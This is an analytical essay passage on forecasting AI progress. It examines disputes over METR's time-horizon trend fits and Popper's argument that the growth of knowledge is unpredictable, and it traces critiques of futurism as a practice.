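METR's time horizons are the most disputed series of this kind. Each point is itself estimated by fitting a curve, and the estimate depends on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but that this would have been nine hours if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes instead of failing a few. The better performance would have lowered its score because the fitted curve could then fall more steeply. Other reasonable choices of curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

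The task lengths are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that one professional's time on a task is within a factor of three of the true length in 80% of cases. For tasks whose length METR had to estimate, the factor is four. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original study's main authors, says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

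*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, examines which trend fits these points. It uses a method from educational testing. Some questions are harder than others, so an examiner comparing students can't rely on the percentage of correct answers alone. She estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the reanalysis, the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. Longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

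The author then let ability depend on release date in four ways. If ability rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve makes it grow faster than that. A power law could bend either way, and on these data it bent upwards. The fourth curve levels off. All four did about equally well at predicting results that the author had left out of the fit, but they lead to very different dates for a 50% horizon of one month and for one of 125 years. (The post connects the longer threshold with the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder.)

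| Curve for ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
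| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves that keep rising reach the first threshold within ten months of each other and the second within about two and a half years, a modest disagreement for such a distant extrapolation. They disagree more with the curve that levels off, and past measurements don't help settle that disagreement. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date stayed where the prior had put it, so the data contained no information about it.

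The intervals in the table are too narrow, as the post says, because they treat the human task times as exact. The dates also depend on the success rate required. For an 80% chance of success on a randomly chosen task of the given length, the straight line reaches one month in October 2030 and 125 years in August 2034, each about two years later than in the table.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, replied that the analysis had left out METR's older measurements, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best, and that the other curves would fit the early years badly. The author refitted all four curves to the full data. They again fitted almost equally well, though all of them fitted poorly around a bend in the trend shortly before mid-2024. That bend counts against the view that the trend has followed one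 smooth curve of any kind over the whole period.

Another LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that the best models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Its author suspected that the exponential came from METR's logistic fit. A METR employee tried a different curve for the chance of success and still got an exponential trend. The employee attributes the trend instead to task lengths being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

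That answers the objection about the logistic fit, but it also shows how much depends on the unit. A commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75% on the tasks, while the horizon roughly tripled from the first to the last. The same progress therefore looks gradual when measured by score and explosive when measured by horizon. Human working time is the more useful unit for judging what AI can replace, but the exponential describes progress measured in that unit, not AI progress in general.

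### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The fitted curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

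They also offer a reason for a slowdown. From September 2024, AI companies began to release models that they had trained to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the abilities of the underlying model:

$$h(d)=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr).$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon of a model released on date $d$, $b$ is the contribution of the base model, $r$ is the contribution of reasoning (zero for models without it), and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. In their preferred version, $b$ and $r$ are both S-curves, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Progress then stalls unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

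The paper's theorem about such products bears on the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis. The product of $k$ identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing until the last, and is flat afterwards. Its percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of curves that haven't yet levelled off, so with three curves it falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. Kurzweil is right that a succession of S-curves can keep growth going long after the first has flattened, but growth stays exponential only if new technologies arrive as fast as old ones level off.

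On METR's original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 165 days from 2023, and 109 days from 2024. This acceleration doesn't match the theorem's steady slowdown. The two-part model can accommodate it, because that model adds reasoning partway through.

Ge and colleagues compare the fits by giving the mean squared error of each. The square root of each error is the size of a typical miss in minutes.

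| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This comparison favours the single S-curve, the apparent clear winner, because it measures squared errors in minutes, which Ge and colleagues chose the curve to minimise. METR chose its exponential to minimise squared errors in the *logarithm* of minutes, and the two-part models maximise the probability of the observed successes and failures.

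Fitting a curve to minutes rather than their logarithms greatly changes how much each model counts. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original tasks, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. If a curve is 10% too low for both, the misses are 0.54 and 17.3 minutes, and after squaring, the second counts about a thousand times as much as the first. In logarithms, the two misses count equally. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models, while a fit in logarithms gives every model equal weight.

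A rough reconstruction shows what this allows. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, here June 2025. The models released on either side of that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes. If the curve also passes through the 56 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, it must have doubled about every 75 days in its early phase. Extended back to March 2023, the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds. That is too low by a factor of around 50, but only by five minutes, so it adds little to the total error.

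The better scale depends on how the measurement errors grow. METR's 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both intervals extend by a factor of about two in each direction from the estimate. The errors grow in proportion to the quantity, so a logarithmic scale is the natural choice. A curve that passes within five minutes of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max estimate isn't much better for it, because the interval is 330 minutes wide.

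Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the comparison of errors isn't fair, that they tested every model on the same data they had fitted it to, and that their own models have more parameters than METR's. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their account as an alternative rather than a refutation. In the abstract, however, they claim that the data don't support exponential growth even in the short term. *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps that claim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

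### What METR measured next

On 19 December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. The paper's 15 models don't include it. One measurement with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes doesn't refute a ceiling of about 200 minutes, but leaving it out made a plateau easier to see.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a horizon that METR now puts at 11 hours and 59 minutes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the curve, because METR had changed its methods. In January it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%. On 3 March it corrected a statistical mistake that had made the fitted success curves too shallow and inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The current estimate for Opus 4.6 includes that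 correction, and it depends heavily on a few public tasks. Using only its private tasks, METR gets 7 hours and 11 minutes.

If we take the lower figure and assume that the new tasks inflate Opus 4.6's result as much as they did GPT-5's, the estimate is about four hours and 40 minutes, still well above 200 minutes. Bringing it down to the ceiling would also require the least favourable choice of success curve, and these adjustments probably overlap. So the single S-curve of Ge and colleagues almost certainly failed within weeks of publication.

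METR's original exponential also predicted poorly. With a doubling time of seven months, the November 2025 figure of 173 minutes would have grown to about four hours by late February. The actual measurement was higher under almost any interpretation, so both sides had underestimated the pace.

The failure of one S-curve is only weak evidence against S-curves in general. Refitting the logistic curve with Opus 4.6 included gives a later inflection point and a higher ceiling. The two-part model has not been ruled out either, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. But by then METR's tasks could no longer distinguish the two forecasts. METR issued its warning about values above 16 hours in May, on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, and none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. If the series flattens from here, the cause may be a shortage of hard tasks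 rather than a slowdown in AI.

### Plateaus that came late

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the paper in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that this gives no information about when it will happen, and that forecasters tend to place the plateau at the time of their forecast.

Alexander gives two other examples of the mistake. One is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. By his account, the rates kept falling steadily, while each new projection showed the decline slowing from about the year it was published. (He allows that South Korea's may have stopped falling last year.) The other is solar power, where forecasters kept expecting yearly installations to level off or fall, and installations kept growing. He attributes these forecasts to a "World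 Energy Organization", but presumably means the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency publishes.

These cases show that serious institutions can make the error repeatedly, but not how common it is, since Alexander picked them for a mock hall of fame of predicted plateaus that didn't come. In his third case, the airspeed record, each generation of engines improved until it hit its limits and a better one replaced it, much as Kurzweil would expect. But the record then levelled off at around 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Someone who had extended the earlier trend through one more change of engine would have been wrong.

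Alexander thinks that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and that a good economist could have seen that no country would fund a successor. That is easier to say afterwards. Still, it identifies the knowledge that would have helped, which was about engines and budgets, and which no amount of staring at the speed record would have supplied. (For trends whose causes nobody understands, he has a separate rule of thumb.)

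He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level, whereas Fisher and Severini put it on the transformationalists. On Norton's account, a forecast that a trend will bend needs the same support as a forecast that it won't.

### Causes and ceilings

The logistic equation began as a description of a mechanism. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until they run short of grass, and an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. In such cases a forecaster can estimate the ceiling without curve fitting, by measuring the field or counting the people who can still catch the disease. Fewer parameters then have to be estimated from the early data, which makes the fit much more trustworthy.

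Internet adoption has a ceiling of this kind at 100% of the population, but Modis's ceiling was lower, at 72%. He attributed such differences to infrastructure and ways of life, both of which could change. The time horizon has no built-in maximum. It will level off only if something that drives it runs short, such as money, computing power or new methods. Forecasters can't identify that shortage in advance from the shape of the curve. Following Norton's advice, they would need to find out what has been producing the trend and ask how long that can continue.

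The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The forecast is based on the growth of spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company can multiply this spending quickly while it is a small part of the computing budget. Once the share is large, the spending can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The forecast may turn out wrong, but people can check its premise without waiting to see whether growth slows, by finding out how companies divide their computing power.

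A forecaster who knows one cause may still miss others, such as AI's help with its own development, which METR reported at Anthropic and which has the opposite effect. A forecaster who models both effects still has to estimate the strength of each. This is hard, but budgets, staff time and experiments on AI assistance all provide evidence. By contrast, the only evidence that could decide between the four curves in the Bayesian reanalysis was the next measurement.

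Ge and colleagues say that the trend's future depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along, and they leave that question to experts in the field. Experts can count chips and power stations, but to predict when the breakthrough will come, they would have to know something about a method that nobody has invented yet.

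## The argument that new knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper thought that the difficulty of foreseeing new discoveries also makes history hard to predict. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have shown, on purely logical grounds, that nobody can predict its future course. If he was right, local sceptics have a reason to think technology is harder to predict than tides, which don't depend on what people will discover.

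### Popper's five steps

Popper used the word "historicism" for any approach to the social sciences that aims mainly at predicting history, and that expects to do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. His chief target was Marxism. The argument goes like this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
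3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can do for societies what theoretical physics does for planets.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

Popper thought that even someone who regards ideas as by-products of economic conditions must accept step 1. He called step 2 decisive and found it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

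He also said the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, so economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The number of 70-year-olds in Britain in 2050 depends only slightly on new knowledge, since those people are already in their forties. The price of electricity in 2050 depends on it much more, and the date of transformative AI even more.

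In *Flogging a Straw Man*, Taylor defends Marx against Popper and accepts the argument only as a proof that nobody can know a society's exact future state. He says broad patterns might still exist, just as an organism goes through recognisable stages of life. According to *Revisiting Popper* (2009), Popper preferred piecemeal predictions and small, correctable reforms.

### Laws and trends

Popper also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A law, such as the law of gravitation, holds everywhere and always, whereas a trend, such as the growth of a population, occurs in a particular place and period and can stop when conditions change. Astronomers can predict that Halley's comet will return in 2061 by combining the law of gravitation with the comet's position and speed. Anyone who projects a trend has to assume that whatever sustains it will continue.

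Popper therefore separated conditional predictions from unconditional prophecies. Suppose a calculation costs $32 million today. A conditional prediction would be "If the price of computing halves every two years, the calculation will cost $1 million in ten years." A forecaster who leaves out the condition is making a prophecy. Popper thought that historicists leave it out because they can't imagine their favourite trend ending.

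Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, argues that trend forecasts are unreliable because forecasters don't know the conditions on which the trend depends. Norton's theory of induction has much the same implication. But Jordan adds that even someone who knows some of the conditions can never be sure of having considered them all. That is true, but astronomers can't list everything that might deflect a comet either. This uncertainty is a reason for wider margins of error, much wider for technology than for comets.

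Popper's distinction also leaves out most explicit forecasts, which give probabilities. Someone who gives a 60% chance that the price of computing will keep halving is neither ignoring the condition the trend depends on nor assuming that it will hold.

### A machine that predicts itself

Popper accepted that his short case for step 2 was not a proof, as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* points out. He published the proof in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to a personal communication from the mathematician Alan Turing in about 1950. He concluded that no scientific predictor, human scientist or calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

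One version imagines a machine that knows all the laws of physics and has to predict its own complete state an hour from now:

1. The machine needs a full description of its present state, and must work out everything it will do in the next hour.
2. What it does in that hour includes working out and writing down the prediction.
3. The prediction must therefore cover every step of its own production, and each step takes time.
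4. The machine can't finish before the hour is up, and by then it has a record of what happened instead of a prediction.

A simpler device shows the same difficulty. At noon it prints a forecast of which of two lamps, red or green, it will light at one o'clock, and then it lights the other one. Its forecast is always wrong, although nothing in the device is random. An engineer who reads the printout and knows the wiring can predict the lamp perfectly.

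So a system that can't predict itself can still be predictable to somebody else. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) draw a similar distinction in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. An observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict all its future states, but it doesn't follow that any part of the universe could. Takacs likewise argues that even a completely deterministic agent can't predict its own future states.

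Popper gave two arguments against the idea that one scientist could predict what another will discover. First, if the first scientist announces her prediction, she may change what the other does. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy helped to bring about the events it foretold. She could keep the prediction secret, but whether she does will depend on what she learns in the meantime, which she can't predict. Second, he argued that a reliable prediction would require her to know nearly everything relevant that the other scientist knows. This is a very large obstacle, but a practical rather than a logical one.

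The formal argument still allows many predictions. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books in 1983, summarised it as the claim that no calculator can predict its own future *with certainty*. Forecasters seldom want certainty, or a complete description of anything. A student of Spanish can't list in January the words she will have learned by June without learning them as she makes the list. But if she has been learning fifty words a week, she can predict that she will know about a thousand more after another twenty weeks.

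Popper's book also argues from a theorem by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. In some systems, a difference at the start, however small, can produce an enormous difference later, so no fixed precision in measuring the present is enough to predict the future. Maynard Smith compared this to what mathematicians now call chaos. Chaos prevents us from forecasting whether it will rain in London on 3 July 2050, but we can still predict that July will be warmer than January.

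### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more memorable version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Her companion asks what a wheel is. She describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because she has just invented it.

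The Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre as confining the argument to inventions that essentially involve a "radically new concept". The article applies this restriction to some forecasts by Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and finds that most involve no such concept. A forecaster can also describe an invention by what it does instead of how it works. MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted that within ten years four people would be able to move a load that then took twenty. She might have been wrong, but she wouldn't have invented anything by saying it. Similarly, some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one.

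Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions the television example but prefers a more basic objection: Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, nobody knows it now. A professor could similarly tell his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody knows the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

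Even so, according to the article, unforeseen discoveries will probably change history, since so many have done so already. That seems right, but it makes the useful part of step 2 an induction from past surprises. Popper, who denied that science uses induction, could hardly have defended it that way. A local sceptic can, but then has to ask how large the surprises have usually been and which quantities they affected.

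### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

In *Against Bayesianism*, Joe Walker asked the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing and a follower of Popper, why the future of civilisation is unpredictable. Deutsch answered with the example of someone in 1900 forecasting future energy supplies. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know that it could provide power, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear energy. Even if somebody had told her about it, she might have concluded that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide wouldn't build up. She couldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

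For Deutsch, a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, one that is hard to alter without spoiling its ability to explain. Prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. He doesn't divide the two by subject, since even the orbit of Mars depends on future knowledge. People might one day learn how to move the planet and want to do it. Astronomers can ignore this possibility because it would take extreme changes in human life, but predictions about the atmosphere have to account for human knowledge, which is already changing it.

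This test allows more forecasts than Deutsch's remarks about civilisation suggest. In the same interview he praised a book by the dissident Andrei Amalrik for explaining why the Soviet system couldn't last. Amalrik had predicted the fate of a whole society more than a decade ahead, saying that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984. It broke up in 1991. He had expected a war with China to bring it down, so his explanation was only partly right. But he came closer than most people who had assumed that it would last, so the growth of knowledge did not make his forecast worthless.

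Deutsch goes further than Popper by denying that a good explanation can give even the *probability* of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect, in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that Noah Zender quotes. This would rule out giving a technology a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, as well as predicting that it will arrive in 2035. The claim is much stronger than saying that nobody can know a discovery in advance, and the examples of the lamp and the wheel don't support it. It could be true only if the growth of knowledge had no regularities that an outsider could measure.

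### Masrani and the climate comparison

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani uses Popper to argue against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do. He thinks Popper proved that nobody can make large-scale, long-term predictions about humanity, and he counts forecasts of AGI among these.

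Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected that this argument would also count against climate policy. The harm from climate change in 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon capture, migration and politics, which nobody can predict in Popper's sense, yet few people conclude that climate policy is pointless. If conditional predictions are good enough for climate policy, Daniel saw no reason to reject conditional predictions about AI, such as "if Moore's law continues, a brain's worth of computation will cost this much in that year". He thought the two problems differ only in degree.

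Masrani replies that climate and AI forecasts do differ in kind, because climate scientists rely on physical laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, whereas AI forecasters rely on trends, which can stop or reverse at any time. Daniel had cited *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* as examples of bad planning around the parts of the future that seem predictable. Masrani thinks they show what happens when people treat trends as laws. He objects to extending trends arbitrarily far, but not to all extrapolation.

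He is right that climate forecasts have a firmer core. Nothing in AI corresponds to the physics of carbon dioxide, and AI's "scaling laws" are measured regularities, not laws in Popper's sense. But the physics gives only the warming that a given amount of emissions would cause. Forecasting the temperature in 2100 also requires forecasting emissions, which depend on trends, politics and inventions. A climate forecast therefore rests partly on laws and partly on trends, and Daniel seems more accurate in describing the difference as one of degree, though a large one.

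Masrani also weakens his own contrast by arguing in an appendix, drawing on the forecaster Nate Silver, that climate predictions made 80 or 100 years ahead are basically meaningless. If so, physical laws haven't made long-run climate forecasts reliable either.

### What a discovery will say and how far it will go

Most of these disputes involve two sorts of forecast. A *content forecast* is a prediction of what a discovery will be, such as the design of the next kind of AI model. A *level forecast* is a prediction that some unspecified discovery will bring a measurable quantity to a certain level by a certain date. Popper's second step is very plausible for content forecasts, at least when the discovery involves a new concept, but it doesn't follow for level forecasts. An amateur who plays the world chess champion can't predict his moves, or she would play as well as he does, but she can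 confidently predict that she will lose.

Computing provides the best-known evidence that levels can be regular. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to about every two years, and chip makers kept roughly to it for decades, using inventions that Moore couldn't have described in 1965, such as machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Moore's forecast may also have helped to make itself true, because chip makers planned around it. If so, it was an example of Popper's Oedipus effect, and the regularity depended partly on companies continuing to pay for it. Other technologies have shown measurable regularities in their costs.

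A simple model shows when unpredictable discoveries can add up to predictable progress. Suppose discoveries arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, and each is worth $d$ doublings of some measure of performance. After $T$ years the expected number of doublings is $\lambda T d$, with a standard deviation of

$$d\sqrt{\lambda T}.$$

If a field makes an average of twenty small discoveries a year, each worth a twentieth of a doubling, a forecaster should expect ten doublings over ten years, with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, or a factor of about 1.6. If the field instead makes an average of one large discovery every five years, each worth five doublings, the expected progress is the same, but the standard deviation is seven doublings, or a factor of more than 100. There is also a 14% chance that the field makes no discoveries, and therefore no progress, in the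 decade.

A forecaster doesn't know what future discoveries will be, but this hardly matters in a field where progress comes from many small ones. The model assumes that discoveries will keep arriving at the same rate. This is an induction like any other, and it fails if the easy discoveries run out or researchers become much more productive. Still, the model replaces Popper's all-or-nothing claim with a question that people can investigate, namely how much of a field's progress has come from a few large steps.

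AI seems to fall between the two fields. Popper's point is a serious objection to forecasts of METR's time horizon more than a few years ahead if reasoning was a single large step, as Ge and colleagues assume, but a much weaker one if reasoning was the visible result of many small improvements.

### Which AI forecasts depend on content

An extrapolation of time horizons is a level forecast. It requires that researchers keep finding improvements, but nobody has to know in advance what those improvements will be. Most survey questions also ask for level forecasts. "When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers?" describes the machines by how well they do existing jobs, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to it.

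A forecaster using a compute-based model has to assume something about the methods a transformative system will use in order to estimate how much computation it will require. The Direct Approach assumes that measured scaling laws will continue to describe those methods. A new method could make the estimate far too high, and if today's methods lack something essential, even the largest amount of computation expected may not be enough. The forecaster can widen the range to allow for these possibilities, but she is still partly guessing what future methods will be.

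Scenarios are the type of forecast that depends most openly on the content of new knowledge. *AI 2027* describes particular technical advances, including models that reason in streams of numbers instead of words. Researchers had already published work on that idea, so *AI 2027* was predicting that companies would adopt and improve a known method. This is easier than predicting an unknown method, but the scenario could still be wrong about each method it names, even if its dates for overall progress turn out to be right.

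Popper's argument is strongest against detailed claims about what happens after AI surpasses human researchers. Someone who says which weapons, medicines or political systems a superintelligent machine would devise is making a content forecast about discoveries that, by her own account, no human could make. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about how likely the Singularity is (the runaway acceleration that Vinge and Kurzweil expect) on the border between two of Popper's categories, prophecy and technological prediction. A technological prediction tells people what they would have to do to get a certain result. The Singularity falls between the two because its advocates present it both as something people will build and as something beyond human understanding. A forecaster can keep to technological prediction by saying what engineers would have to achieve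 and how fast they are approaching it, and by leaving the aftermath vague.

Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, similarly argues that Popper's critique goes too far, and that some study of the long-run future can make falsifiable claims. A forecast that a given level will be reached by a given date is falsifiable, and so is the claim that a level will not be reached.

### Rutherford, Szilard and confident denials

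"Nobody will build AGI before 2050" is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge, because it implies that the discoveries made before then will not be enough. Masrani calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. If Popper's argument makes that prediction nonsensical, it must make the opposite prediction nonsensical too.

Nuclear physics provides the classic example. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good grounds for saying so, because physicists transformed atoms by firing particles at them, and so few hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released.

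The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper. By his own account, he was walking through London that autumn when he thought of a way round the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, and so on, and a large enough lump of the element would keep the process going by itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. In December 1942 he was present when a team led by Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago.

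Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but he wrongly assumed that there were no others, a mistake Popper warns against in his second step. A denial is much safer when it rests on a physical law. Physicists who say that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine are also predicting what will be invented, but they can cite the conservation of energy. People who deny that AGI will arrive by some date have no comparable law and usually argue, as Rutherford did, from the shortcomings of current methods.

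Szilard's idea also shows how much someone can foresee without knowing the content of a discovery. He knew what the missing element had to do but not which element it was, and he spent years investigating the wrong ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the crucial evidence in December 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons for other reasons. The general idea of atomic power was not new in 1933. H. G. Wells had put it in a novel in 1914, so Deutsch's example works for 1900 but not for 1915.

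A single famous mistake doesn't show that denials usually fail, and a prediction of success in the same field failed just as clearly. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades people would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner. More than seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies electricity. Like Szilard, Bhabha could say what the discovery had to achieve, but neither had a record of similar discoveries from which to estimate how long it would take.

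## What critics say is wrong with futurism as a practice

Popper's argument, if it works, limits every forecaster, however careful. Other critics think futurists make characteristic mistakes, which a reader can learn to recognise.

### From novels to institutes

People wrote about the far future long before anyone made a profession of it. In 1771 the French writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier published a novel about the year 2440, when philosopher-kings rule and society has abolished slavery, taxes and coffee. In 1902 H. G. Wells claimed that the future is as settled as the past and just as knowable. Whatley and Agar (2025) tell this history to criticise it, and find that writers throughout it take the latest breakthroughs and imagine where they might lead.

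Ossip Flechtheim, a German professor, began to speak of "futurology" in the mid-1940s. He regarded it as a new science and wanted universities to teach it, according to the introduction to his *Futurology* (1972). The American armed forces also wanted forecasts. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes a 1945 report for the Army Air Forces that surveyed wartime technology and suggested what to develop next.

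RAND, a think tank that began as an air force project, developed the Delphi method for combining expert opinions:

1. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously, for example by naming the year in which they expect an invention.
2. The organisers send everyone the middle answer and the spread.
3. Experts whose answers are far from the middle explain why.
4. Everyone answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop moving much.

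Anonymity keeps a famous professor from dominating the panel. But experts can agree and still be wrong, and they may converge because they dislike standing out. Time's *The Futurists* (1966) reported that forecasters also admitted they couldn't predict the timing or nature of basic breakthroughs.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research centre, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 "very likely" technical innovations. At the time, the sociologist Daniel Bell was chairing a Commission on the Year 2000 for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Institute for the Future opened in 1968, and two years later Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* brought futurism to a mass audience. Toffler thought that rapid change was making people ill at ease, and that they would cope better if they thought more about the future.

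### Enlarging the present

In *The Year 2000 and All That* (1968), the sociologist Robert Nisbet, an early critic, described a growing "historical-prediction business" with its own institutes and techniques. He doubted that game theory and the other techniques added anything to the old practice of noticing continuities and extending them into the future.

According to Elkins, Nisbet held that trends are always constructed after the fact. A historian can connect past events into a trend, but the trend doesn't determine what happens next. Forecasters can't foresee chance events or the influence of one remarkable person, so they can safely predict only that schools, families and magazines will still exist. To make a more exciting prediction, they have to exaggerate some feature of the present.

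In 1968, amid student protests across America, the president of the Carnegie Corporation predicted that militant students would also be demonstrating in 2000, but with crew cuts. National Journal cites this as evidence that predictions reflect the time in which people make them. Bell's commission expected threats to privacy and a decline in the work ethic, but Bell later conceded in Time's *Can The Millennium Deliver?* that it had overlooked the changing role of women. That change was already under way in 1967, but the commission's members apparently weren't debating it.

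A reader can check for this fault by comparing a forecast with the headlines from the year it appeared. If nearly everything in the forecast was already widely discussed, the forecaster probably extended whatever was most visible at the time. Another warning sign is a forecast in which one thing changes enormously and everything else stays the same.

In their defence, Kahn and Wiener told readers what they were leaving out by calling their basic projection "surprise-free", and they subtitled their paper in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) "A Framework for Speculation". Forecasters also have only the present to draw evidence from. A forecaster who changes her date for AGI whenever new test results come out may be following fashion, but she may also be updating correctly.

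Nisbet's charge also counts against some sceptics. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer calls the expectation that tomorrow will be more or less like today the best bet anyone can make. It is an excellent bet for the next day, but using it to forecast thirty years ahead is another way of enlarging the present.

### Price and demand

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, argued that many forecasters went wrong because they fell for the technology or the spirit of the times and neglected the market. According to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*, he and Conrad Berenson reviewed a sample of forecasts from the previous twenty years in the mid-1980s and found that fewer than one in four had come true. Schnaars expanded the argument in *Megamistakes* (1989). *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, puts the share of accurate forecasts at about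 20%.

An engineer may be satisfied that a machine can do the job, but a buyer also considers its price and whether it does the job better than what she already has. The fax machine worked decades before buyers found it worth having. *Quote dump for megamistakes*, a collection of passages from Schnaars's book, includes his account of how sales took off only after prices fell and performance improved, reaching nearly 300,000 machines in 1987.

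Sometimes the obstacle is the law rather than the price. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives the example of digital music. MP3 compression solved the technical problem, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted the product, but there were no licensing agreements or workable ways to pay.

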